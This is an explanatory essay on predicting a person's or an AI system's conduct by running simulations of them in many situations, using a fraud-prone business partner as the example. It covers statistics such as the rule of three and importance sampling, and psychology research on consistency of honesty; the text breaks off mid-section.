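# Predicting what a person or an AI system will do by simulating them in many situations

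## What does it mean to test a person by simulating them?

A simulation of a person is any model that, given a situation, outputs what that person would do in it. Weather services run models of the atmosphere to forecast storms, and some writers have proposed similarly running models of people to find out whether someone deserves trust before anything depends on it. Crude simulations of people exist today, but those that might settle a question of character would require technology that nobody has. AI systems differ because a developer can copy a program exactly.

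Suppose you are about to give a prospective business partner control of money that belongs to both of you. He could move some of it to himself, and you would not notice for at least a while. You have his references, his record and your impression of him from a few dinners. Now suppose you could first simulate him in a thousand situations where he could profit from fraud, such as when the auditor leaves early, a supplier offers a kickback, or a client overpays by mistake in the month when the bank is about to take the partner's house. You could then count how often the simulated partner takes the money. What you can conclude from that count depends on the sort of model you ran, how realistic the situations were, and what you were trying to predict.

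### Where the idea comes from

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes an early version of this idea using brain emulations, hypothetical programs that each reproduce the workings of one scanned brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Someone with an emulation could save its state and run as many copies as the hardware allowed, each starting with the motives and loyalties of the saved version. To get trustworthy workers, they could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect the running software, and then staff a whole organisation with copies of the saved version that passed. Because copies' values might change as their experiences diverged, Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one.

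Shulman wanted to know whether groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, which he called superorganisms, would outcompete ordinary individuals. His scheme wasn't meant for vetting strangers, and it differs from the partnership because his organisation tests a saved state and then employs that same state. You would test a copy of your partner and then do business with the man himself, who can't be restored to the state you tested. After the scan, he may change if he divorces, makes a bad investment or falls in with new friends.

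The argument also assumes that emulations reliably mimic behaviour, that copying them is cheap, and that the copies accept deletion. For timing, Shulman relied on a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates suggested that emulation might be feasible by mid-century. He left open whether emulations would have mental states, since his argument depends only on their behaviour.

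In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage about staged situations and does not dispute that such tests would reveal loyalty. He objects that genetic and cultural evolution have long pushed human minds towards fitting into loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He adds that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman expected from shared values. In the partnership example, the least corruptible candidate may not be the one who can run the business, and a contract plus an outside accountant might give you much of what you wanted from the simulation. However, contracts only work for conduct that somebody can observe and enforce, and fraud is mostly hidden.

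Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a society of emulations, or "ems", in which this sort of testing is routine. Ems agree to occasionally enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality while inside, and each simulation usually serves several functions. *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, extends the idea to evidence. A court could consult an archived copy of someone from just before a key event to infer what he knew and intended. It could also look for unconscious bias by running split tests on short-lived copies, presumably giving them versions of a case that differ in one detail.

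Hanson assumed that ems would be cheap to copy, that they could run at different speeds, and that brains would remain so poorly understood that nobody could usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. The last assumption matters here because if even the people who run a mind cannot read its workings in any depth, the main way left to find out what it would do is to place it in situations and watch. He also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That ordering now looks wrong, since programs that imitate people in conversation are common and human emulations do not exist. His confidence in his analysis was modest. A Slate Star Codex review of the book quotes him as expecting it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition.

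Hanson's *Bits Of Secrets*, on Overcoming Bias, makes a related proposal to copy both the person who wants to be trusted and the person deciding whether to trust him. The copies talk inside a sealed box, where the first explains his secret reasons to the second. The second copy answers "yes" or "no", and the operators erase the box so that nothing else gets out. Your partner could, for example, show his private accounts to a copy of you without you learning what was in them. Hanson noticed that the partner's copy might threaten yours, and suggested adding an independent judge who could void the result. The box would establish what the partner has done so far, but finding out what he would do with your money requires simulating him handling it.

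In 2021, Holden Karnofsky wrote about detailed computer simulations of specific people, which he called "digital people". Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* acknowledges a large debt to Hanson's book. It mostly assumes that digital people would be just like us, conscious and with human rights, except that they could be copied, run at other speeds and placed in virtual environments. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* describes how a digital person might learn about his own prejudices. He makes several copies of himself and has them hear arguments from different speakers, who vary in apparent race, gender and other traits. If the copies reach different conclusions, he has found a bias. Karnofsky adds that people might have to do this even if they disliked the idea, because others could ask how biased they were and expect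 clear data.

That remark applies most closely to the partnership, where you would be the one asking. But Karnofsky's experiments depend on the copy's cooperation. He suggests that a copy might help because it shares the goal, because it will get a pleasant retirement in return, or because it regards the original as the same person as itself. A copy of a dishonest partner has none of these reasons to help you catch him, and it has the same reasons he does to look honest. A test for fraud therefore needs a copy that believes the staged situation is real, which is much more than a test for bias needs when the subject is curious about the answer.

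### Three kinds of simulation

Shulman, Hanson and Karnofsky all had something like a brain emulation in mind. The definition at the start is broader and covers things that work in very different ways.

A statistical model of a person is a formula fitted to data on many people and then applied to one. Its inputs are a short list of variables describing the situation, such as the sum at stake, the chance of detection and the partner's debts. It returns a probability of fraud without acting out the situation. Lenders commonly use models of this type to produce credit scores, which predict whether an applicant will repay. The weakness of such models here is that they give the same forecast for any two people with the same entries and ignore anything about the situation that nobody recorded.

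A digital twin is a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text, that is given detailed data about one person and instructed to answer or act as that person. It receives a written description of a situation and responds in writing, for example with a reply to the supplier or an instruction to the bank. The scene can continue over many exchanges. Frank on Fraud's *Scammers Can Now Clone Your Personality With AI*, a blog post, describes a study that compared participants with AI copies of themselves on political questions, a personality test and economic games. One was a trust game, a small laboratory version of the partnership, in which a player hands over money and hopes that the other will return some of it. The post overstates the copies' accuracy, and a twin that matches a person's opinions can still be wrong about how that person will act.

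A brain emulation would receive the kind of signals that eyes and ears send, and would return the signals that move a mouth or a hand. No emulation of a human brain exists. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* said in 2021 that creating one was not possible, mainly because so little is known about what the brain does, though Karnofsky would bet that it will eventually be possible.

The same FAQ uses the example of Jerry Rice, the American football player, who was simulated in the video game *Madden NFL 98*. The simulated Rice ran, caught and dropped the ball as much like the real one as programmers of the time could manage, but he did nothing outside a football match. Every existing simulation has some such boundary, usually a less obvious one. A digital twin built from a man's interviews and survey answers may be good at predicting his answers in interviews and surveys, but no amount of success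 there shows whether it can predict what he will do when he alone can see the ledger.

### Who is copied and what is staged

A run can mislead if either agent fidelity or environment fidelity is low. Agent fidelity is how closely the simulated party matches the real one. Environment fidelity is how closely the simulated situation matches the real one, as the simulated party experiences it. Suppose the simulated partner leaves the money alone in all thousand runs. The real partner may be honest, but the same result could occur if the model is a poor copy that is more honest than he is. It could also occur if the model is an excellent copy but the simulated office was so obviously fake that the model behaved differently than it would in a real one.

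How good the simulated environment must be depends on its use. Karnofsky thought that a digital person would need only a "good enough" virtual body and surroundings, since talking, reading and typing cover most office work. That seems right for work, but in a test of honesty the person must also believe the surroundings are real and face the pressures that lead people to commit fraud in life, such as a real debt or a colleague who already profits from it. Simply telling a digital twin that he is in debt puts much less pressure on him than living with the debt for two years would.

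For human beings, then, a simulation has to imitate both the agent and the environment. Employers have long used job simulations, which imitate only the environment. The real applicant faces an invented situation while assessors watch. The US Merit Systems Protection Board has studied this method for federal hiring, according to Federal News Network's *MSPB sees real results from job simulations*. The Sun Journal, a regional American newspaper, traces the practice to the German military's selection of officers in the First World War and dates its wide use in the United States to around 1970. It describes one candidate who spent half a day working on a software problem presented by a role-player, assembling a computer, and being interviewed by a panel. Agent fidelity is perfect because the agent is the candidate himself. But he knows he is being assessed, he remembers the earlier exercises,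 and he could not be put through a thousand of them.

Testing an AI system avoids those last limits. Its developer can run the same program customers will use, from the same starting state each time and with no memory of earlier runs, as often as the budget allows. If the settings, instructions and connected tools are also the same, the test puts the real agent in a simulated situation. Most of the remaining doubt is then about environment fidelity, or how closely that situation matches a real one. When you simulate your partner, a surprising result could also come from an inaccurate copy of them.

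### What the runs are supposed to predict

Someone who asks "Will he commit fraud?" could want any of three predictions. The first is whether he will take the money on a particular day, such as when a large payment arrives on March 9. The second is how often he would take it across the range of situations he will face in the business. The third is what conditions would have to hold before he would take it.

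A little notation keeps them apart. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that he commits fraud in a situation of type *s*, and let *w*(*s*) be the share of such situations among all those he will meet. The frequency is then the weighted average

*F* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*),

summed over all the types. The conditions are the way *p*(*s*) rises and falls as the situation changes. The single act is one draw, yes or no, from *p*(*s*) in whatever situation actually turns up.

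Suppose the simulated partner commits fraud in 40 of the thousand runs, a rate of 4%. Of those 40 frauds, 36 occur in the 100 runs where he was both deep in debt and the only person who had to sign, and four occur in the other 900. His rate is 36% under those conditions and less than 0.5% otherwise. If the real business will put him in that position 1% of the time, the expected fraud rate is about 0.8%. If it will do so half the time, the expected rate is about 18%. The 4% rate depends on the mix of situations you chose to simulate, so it describes your partner only if he faces the same mix at work.

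He will also influence which situations he faces. *Selection Effects on Dishonest Behavior*, a study from the Prague University of Economics and Business, let participants choose whether to enter a task that allowed cheating. Its results suggest that people low in moral character are likely to dominate such settings and cheat extensively. When there was an entry fee, fewer people were interested, and the cheating became more intense. A partner in control of the accounts can similarly shape his situation by proposing that one signature is enough, or by finding reasons to change the auditor. So the weights *w*(*s*) depend partly on him, and a simulation that puts him in ready-made situations never shows him arranging them.

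An average can also hide what you most want to know, such as whether a person is honest only when others can see it. *Honest Lies* reports an experiment in which participants predicted die rolls and then reported the outcomes themselves, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were willing to give up money to appear honest, but only 44% showed an intrinsic preference for honesty. Once people had established an honest appearance, they cheated as much as they could. Someone who behaves this way would seem honest if you only simulated situations where others could see his honesty. You could detect the pattern by varying what others can see and comparing the results, which is the same logic as Hanson's split tests and Karnofsky's copies with different speakers.

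The single act matters least to you, though it is what people tend to imagine when they hear of the idea. A partnership lasts for years, so your money doesn't depend on one afternoon in March. You also couldn't simulate that exact afternoon in advance, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. (Hanson's court is better placed because it asks about a past act and has a copy saved from just before it.) A single act matters more when a deal has one decisive moment, such as a transfer of the whole fund to an account that he alone controls. Even then, repeated runs would give you only a probability for that moment, and you would base your decision on it.

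Knowing how often a partner would act badly helps you decide whether to sign an agreement, how much to invest and what insurance is worth, and knowing the conditions in which he would do so helps you decide what to write into the agreement. If the partner in the invented example is dangerous only when he is in debt and signs alone, you can require a second signature on every payment and still go into business with him.

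## What could a thousand simulated runs tell you?

A thousand runs give you a count of frauds. To turn that count into the risk of going into business with your partner, you need some arithmetic and several numbers that the runs cannot supply. All the figures about the partner here are made up for illustration.

### Adding up the situations

The formula for the frequency of fraud, *F* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*), also works when each situation *s* is a whole future for the business, such as one way its first five years could go. Then *w*(*s*) is the chance of that future, *p*(*s*) is the chance of fraud in it, and *F* is the chance that your partner defrauds you at some point in those five years.

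Suppose he steals only when the business is close to insolvency. That happens in 2% of futures, and when it happens he takes the money 40% of the time. The sum has two terms:

*F* = 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.008

This is 0.8%, or one partnership in 125. If whoever wrote the thousand situations thought of kickbacks, careless auditors and clients who overpay, but never of insolvency, the simulated partner will behave perfectly in all thousand runs, and would do so in a million, even if he were an exact copy of the real partner.

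This happens because a simulation computes its own sum, Σ *v*(*s*) × *q*(*s*), where *v*(*s*) is the share of runs given to situation *s*, and *q*(*s*) is the simulated partner's chance of fraud in that situation. In the example, *q* is right everywhere, but *v* is zero for the one situation in which he steals. The estimate can also be wrong because *v* is right but *q* is not. If you gave insolvency its proper 2% of the runs, but the copy stole in only 10% of them because it was a poor likeness or didn't treat the crisis as real, the estimated risk would be 0.2%.

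If you had drawn the thousand futures at random in their true proportions, about 20 would have included insolvency, and you would expect about eight thefts from a faithful copy. The chance of seeing no thefts would be around 0.03%, compared with 45% for a hundred runs. So a thousand runs are plenty to expose this weakness, as long as somebody knows to include insolvency and roughly how often it occurs. You would have to get that frequency from other sources, such as records of how often similar firms run out of cash. If the true figure is 6% rather than 2%, the risk of theft triples to 2.4%.

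### When no run shows a fraud

Surgeons face a similar problem when they have done an operation many times without a serious complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that such a record does not mean the risk is zero. They recommended a simple formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, for estimating the largest risk consistent with that record.

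To derive it, suppose your partner's chance of fraud in each run is *F*. His chance of staying honest in one run is 1 − *F*, and his chance of staying honest in *n* independent runs is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The larger *F* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is close to −*F*. So *n* × *F* ≈ 3, and

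*F* ≈ 3/*n*

For a thousand clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of thousand-run tests would come out clean. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean runs. Eypasch and colleagues give the formula for *n* above 30 because the approximation is rougher for small samples.

The limit applies to your partner only if the copy is faithful, the situations are representative and the runs are independent. Without the insolvency scenario, the situations aren't representative, so a man with a 0.8% risk can pass a test whose limit is 0.3%. Independence is easier to overlook. Suppose your thousand runs are 20 scenarios, each repeated 50 times with different names and dates, and the simulated partner does the same thing in every repeat of a scenario. You then have only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit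 is about 14%.

You also need to know what one run represents. A thousand runs without fraud might be much less reassuring than they sound if each run is a single tempting occasion rather than a five-year future, because the 0.3% is then a limit per occasion. A partner who faces 200 independent occasions, with a 0.3% chance of fraud at each, has a 45% chance of committing fraud at least once (1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45).

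Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the general version of this calculation to AI models. If the chances of a bad answer to *n* queries are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

They estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, even when a typical answer is harmless. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries. You could similarly put the simulated partner through each situation many times. If he steals once in 200 attempts at a situation, a single run would usually miss it, but repeated runs could reveal it and show you where to look for worse situations. The extrapolation assumes that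 the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it wouldn't correct for a test set that left out insolvency.

The rule of three also leaves out everything you knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. The paper instead starts from the old agent's record, gives it about as much weight as data from 28 patients, and then updates on the 167. The resulting estimate of the next patient's risk is 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%. You could start from the fraud rate among people with your partner's record in the same way,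 but when the data contain no frauds, the answer depends heavily on that starting point.

### Running a wrong model more often

In the earlier example, the simulated partner committed fraud in 4% of a thousand runs. Another thousand would give a slightly different count. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the simulated rate and *n* is the number of runs. Here it is about 0.6 percentage points, so the simulated partner's long-run rate is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. With 100,000 runs and the same 4%, the range would shrink to between 3.9% and 4.1%.

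Both ranges describe the simulated partner. If the real man would commit fraud in 10% of the same situations, the simulation has a bias of six points, and running it more often doesn't help. The average squared error of the estimate is

bias² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*

and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. In this example the typical error is 6.03 points after a thousand runs and 6.00 after 100,000. The extra 99,000 runs have bought you almost nothing except a misleadingly narrow range.

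Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, studied this problem in surveys where language models stand in for people. In their example, 40% of real people would answer yes to a question, but 60% of simulated people would. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 answers on, it is so narrow that it misses the true 40%. They propose testing the simulation on questions that real people have already answered, to find how many simulated answers you can use before the intervals miss the truth too often. They use this to estimate how many real respondents a model is worth. On American opinion questions, the best of the eight models they tested, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 or fewer. A thousand simulated answers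 therefore contained far less information than a thousand real ones, even though these surveys measured population averages, which should be easier to predict than one person's behavior.

If you build several different simulations of your partner and they all agree, they could all be making the same mistake. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested six language-model simulators on opinion surveys covering 60 questions and 12 countries. The six simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between them was still a useful warning that an estimate might be wrong.

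Known human answers did help. Zerhoudi measured the average bias on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9, while corrections from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. To do the same for your partner, you would simulate other people who have already had control of somebody else's money, compare the simulations with what those people did, and adjust his result accordingly. Correcting a fraud simulation with data on how well it predicts political opinions would probably be as unhelpful as the unrelated questions were.

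Comparisons between conditions may be safer than absolute rates. When Zerhoudi compared two countries, any error that was the same in both cancelled out, and the average error was 16.6 points, against 19.9 for single countries. If a simulation understates your partner's rate of fraud by three points whether or not he is in debt, it still gets the effect of debt right. But I expect the bias to be larger in a crisis he has never been through, because the simulation has less relevant information.

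### What a flag means

To get a verdict rather than a rate, you could use a test that flags anyone whose simulated copy commits fraud more often than some threshold. Suppose 2% of prospective partners are fraudulent, and the test flags 90% of them and 10% of the honest ones.

Out of 10,000 prospective partners, 200 are fraudulent and the test flags 180 of them. The other 9,800 are honest and the test flags 980 of them. So 180 of the 1,160 flagged partners, or 15.5%, are fraudulent. Among the 8,840 whom the test doesn't flag, 20 are fraudulent, or about 0.2%. A flag greatly raises your estimate of the chance of fraud, from 2% to 15.5%, but about five out of six flagged partners are honest. Whether that justifies turning someone away is partly a question of fairness.

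The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of prospective partners who are fraudulent), *d* for the share of fraudulent partners that the test flags, and *a* for the share of honest partners that it flags. Then

chance that a flagged partner is fraudulent = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *a*)

Changing one input at a time gives these invented cases:

| Base rate (*b*) | Fraudulent partners flagged (*d*) | Honest partners flagged (*a*) | Chance of fraud if flagged | Chance of fraud if not flagged |
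|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 16.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 64.7% | 0.2% |

When fraud is rare, the chance that a flagged partner is fraudulent depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching 99% of fraudulent partners instead of 90% barely changes that chance, whereas cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% makes a flagged partner more likely than not to be fraudulent. Catching more fraudulent partners mainly makes it safer to trust a partner who passes.

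False-alarm rates are hard to estimate. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. If the test never gave false alarms, she certainly had it. If the false-alarm rate was at the rule of three's upper limit, her chance of having it was about 2%. Their own estimate of the rate, which drew on medical advice, gave about 5%, so the supposedly cautious upper limit had made the danger look smaller. To estimate a fraud test's false-alarm rate, you would need results for many people whose later conduct you knew, and your records would wrongly count fraudsters who were never caught as honest.

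Testing a flagged partner again helps only if the second test makes different mistakes. If a second test with the same error rates and independent errors also flagged the partner, the chance of fraud would rise from 15.5% to about 62%. Another thousand runs of the same simulation would mostly repeat any error that caused the first flag.

A clean result has a similar limit. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the simulation lacks whatever would make a fraudulent partner steal. Suppose also that it always catches a fraudulent partner if nothing is missing, and never flags an honest one. If 2% of partners are fraudulent, a partner with a clean result still has a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent, and adding more runs won't lower it.

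### Tempting him on purpose

If you simulate a business's futures in proportion to how likely they are, most runs will cover months when nobody would steal anything. You could instead put your business partner near insolvency in all thousand runs, with no auditor and a bank account only he can see. If he steals in 400 of them, you know to insist on a cash reserve. But 40% is his rate under those conditions, so it would be a serious mistake to quote it as the overall chance that he will defraud you.

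AI developers make the same distinction. Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is in any independently chosen set of inputs. Deployment simulation, which runs an unreleased model on real past conversations, can estimate how often a behaviour occurs, though not necessarily accurately. If the behaviour is rare enough, it may appear too few times to measure.

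Importance sampling combines the two approaches. As Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, explains, you take extra samples from the region where the rare event happens and then correct for the distortion. Each run counts in proportion to how common its situation is in reality, divided by how common you made it in the test:

estimated *F* = (1/*n*) × Σ *fᵢ* × *w*(*sᵢ*)/*v*(*sᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the situation in run *i*, and *fᵢ* is 1 if that run ended in fraud and 0 otherwise. Suppose you simulate insolvency in 500 runs and ordinary futures in another 500, and fraud occurs in 200 of the insolvency runs and none of the others. Insolvency makes up 2% of real futures but 50% of your runs, so each fraud counts as 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. The 200 frauds add up to 8, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct answer, 0.8%.

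You also get a much more precise estimate of what he does in a crisis. With 20 insolvency runs, the standard error on his 40% rate is about 11 percentage points, and with 500 it is about two. But you learn less about ordinary futures. By the rule of three, 500 clean runs there are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for the 980 in a proportional test. That added uncertainty matters because ordinary futures are 98% of the total.

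Reweighting can also go wrong without an obvious warning. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project, which should take around 18 days on average, will take more than 70. When he first made every task four times longer on average and reweighted 10,000 runs, a single run carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about five equally weighted runs. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better. With 200,000 runs, it gave a probability of about three in 100,000. In the partnership, making everything in your partner's life go wrong at once could similarly produce many frauds in futures so improbable that they barely help you estimate the real risk.

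You can also estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose 10% of futures contain a very bad year, 20% of those lead to near insolvency, and your partner steals in 40% of those. The product is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.8% again, but you can estimate each factor from a modest number of runs. Eshra and colleagues automate this for language models. They keep the inputs that produced the most extreme behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat, multiplying the fractions as they go. They used artificial prompts to test the method on answers that are far too long or repetitive, and they warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

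If the agent is a program, you can alter the agent instead of the situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a version of a language model that was more prone to harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires the probability of each answer under both versions, which you can compute for a language model if you have access to its internals, but not for a person.

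None of these methods can correct for a situation you left out. Owen writes that importance sampling requires every case in which the event can happen to have some chance of being sampled. If insolvency can't appear in your runs, you will have no insolvency runs to reweight. Owen recommends sampling extra cases for each way a system can fail, but limits this to the ways "that we know of".

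## How consistent is a person's honesty, and how well is it predicted without simulation?

The calculations so far assumed that your partner has a stable probability of fraud, *p*(*s*), in each type of situation. If people's honesty changed at random from day to day, you couldn't learn anything lasting from even a perfect copy. One well-chosen test would be enough, instead of a thousand runs, if everyone were simply honest or dishonest. Psychologists have studied where people fall between those extremes for about a century. Their results also set a benchmark, because a simulation is only worth running if it predicts conduct better than a questionnaire or a person's record does.

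### Children with a chance to cheat

The classic study is *Studies in Deceit* (1928), by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College, Columbia University. They gave about 11,000 schoolchildren, mostly aged eight to sixteen, seemingly unsupervised chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they collected the children's papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with an answer key so that the children could mark their own work. A changed answer showed that a child had cheated. In another, children had to mark small circles on a page with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score meant they had peeked. Hartshorne and May also had children report their own results in athletic contests, and gave them puzzle boxes containing a coin to see whether they would return the coin.

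Time's *Cheater Children*, a news report from the period, describes tests that May ran on 245 pupils in a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched closely, 3% of the children cheated, and more cheated when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

To predict what one child will do, you need to know whether the same children cheat each time. Hartshorne and May found that the correlation between one kind of test and another averaged only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that two tests rank the children identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Nearly identical tests correlated much more strongly. Copying from an answer key on a general-knowledge test had a correlation of close to 0.8 with copying from a key on a parallel test about six months later.

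If 30% of children cheat on each of two tests and the correlation between cheating on one and cheating on the other is 0.2, a child who cheated on the first has a 44% chance of cheating on the second, compared with 24% for a child who was honest on the first. If the correlation is 0.8, those chances are 86% and 6%.

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations, with little sign of a single underlying trait. If they were right, catching your partner padding his expenses helps you a lot in predicting his future expense claims, but much less in predicting what he would do if a client overpaid. Repeating a test shows how closely people's behaviour matches their own earlier behaviour, so researchers use test-retest consistency as a benchmark for digital twins.

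### One act and the average of many

Forty years later, the psychologist Walter Mischel used these and similar results to challenge his field. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he wrote that correlations between someone's behaviour in one situation and in another rarely exceeded about 0.3, and that personality questionnaires predicted behaviour in particular situations about equally badly. He argued that traits such as honesty or conscientiousness explained so little of what people did that psychologists should pay more attention to the situations and to how people interpreted them.

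Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists had been trying to predict the wrong thing. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. A person's average over many days predicted their average over other days well, although one day predicted another poorly. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, explain that many passing influences affect what someone does on a single occasion, so a personal pattern may appear only in an average over several.

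You can calculate how much averaging helps with the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Score each act for honesty, and scale the scores so that their variance across people is 1. Treat each score as the person's general level of honesty plus everything particular to that occasion. If two acts on different occasions have a correlation of *r*, then the general level accounts for *r* of the variance, and the particulars account for the other 1 − *r*. When you average *k* acts, the general level stays the same, but the particulars partly cancel out, so their variance falls to (1 − *r*)/*k*. Two averages of *k* different acts have only the general level in common, so the correlation between them is

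*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single acts correlate at only *r* = 0.2, averages of *k* = 10 acts correlate strongly, at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71.

Averaging past acts helps much less if you want to predict a single new act, because that act still depends on its own circumstances. If *r* is the correlation between any two single acts, the correlation between the average of *k* acts and a new one is *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which can never exceed √*r*.

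| Acts averaged (*k*) | Correlation with the average of *k* other acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

With a single-act correlation of 0.2, the last column approaches 0.45 as you observe more acts, but never exceeds it. So from a long record you could judge fairly well how your partner's overall rate of dishonesty ranks against other people's, but you would still be quite unsure what he will do when the large payment arrives on March 9.

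Hartshorne and May's data show the same effect. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley pointed out in a 1983 paper on aggregation that a group of tests for copying correlated at 0.52 with a group of tests for other kinds of classroom cheating, even though single tests correlated at only about 0.2. So there was a general tendency to cheat, but a single test measured it poorly.

Mischel did not think that averaging made traits good predictors of behaviour across situations. In 1982, he and Philip Peake published a study of conscientiousness among students at Carleton College in Minnesota. A student's behaviour in one situation was fairly stable over time, but it was only weakly related to her behaviour in other situations, even after they averaged over many occasions of each. For example, watching a student arrive at fifty lectures would help you predict her punctuality at later lectures, but it wouldn't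 help much in predicting whether she keeps her room tidy.

The table's formula assumes that the acts you average are a fair sample of the situations you care about. But your partner's references mostly describe things he did in front of other people. The die-roll experiment in *Honest Lies* suggested that many people behave honestly to look honest, so even a hundred such acts might not help you much in predicting what he does when nobody can check.

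Mischel later tried to explain why a person behaves differently in different situations. In 1994, he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright published a study of children at a residential summer camp, where observers had watched each child for an average of more than 150 hours. The observers noted how each child reacted when, for example, another child teased him or an adult warned him. Of two children with the same overall rate of verbal aggression, one might lash out when adults warned him but get on well with other children, while the other did the reverse. Many children kept their own pattern throughout the summer. The researchers called these patterns "if-then" profiles because they describe what a child does if a particular situation arises.

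An if-then profile describes how *p*(*s*) changes with *s*. Suppose two candidates would each commit fraud in 1% of situations, one only when he is deep in debt and the other only when he feels his partner has cheated him. They would get the same general honesty score, but you would want to write different contracts with them.

### Cheating in the laboratory and outside it

Modern experiments usually test adults or students with small sums of money. Participants roll a die in private and get paid according to the number they report, or grade their own answers to puzzles. Researchers have run more than 500 experiments with tasks like these. Most measure how much a group cheats, and far fewer test the same people twice.

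In *Who cheats?*, Keller and Kiss (2024) followed the same adolescents over two rounds of data collection. Surprisingly few cheated in both, and background characteristics had no consistent relationship with cheating. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects for most of the characteristics measured. If the same holds for adults, catching someone in one lie is weak evidence about whether they will lie again, and data such as their family background add little.

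Some of the inconsistency in these experiments probably comes from the measurement. If a task pays people for reporting that they rolled a six, one honest person in six will truthfully report one, and the experimenter can't tell her from a liar. This lowers the correlation between two tasks even if everyone's honesty is stable. A simulation wouldn't have this problem, since you could see what the simulated die showed.

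Personality predicts some cheating. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies to measure the link between cheating and Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. People who scored higher on it cheated less, and once the researchers had accounted for it, no other basic trait improved the prediction. The scores come from questionnaires, so a dishonest person could claim to be honest. Participants in such studies usually have no reason to make a good impression, but your partner has a very good reason to make one.

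In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, Markowitz and Levine (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for money in a situation that either encouraged or discouraged it. They argued that the effects of personality and situation may not simply add up. For example, someone with firm principles might refuse to cheat in both situations, while someone without them might cheat only when the situation encourages it. If you tested them only in the discouraging situation, they would look equally honest. A formula that adds a fixed score for each person's character to a fixed score for each situation's temptation would miss this, but a simulation that reproduced their reactions would capture it.

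Several studies have compared laboratory cheating with conduct elsewhere:

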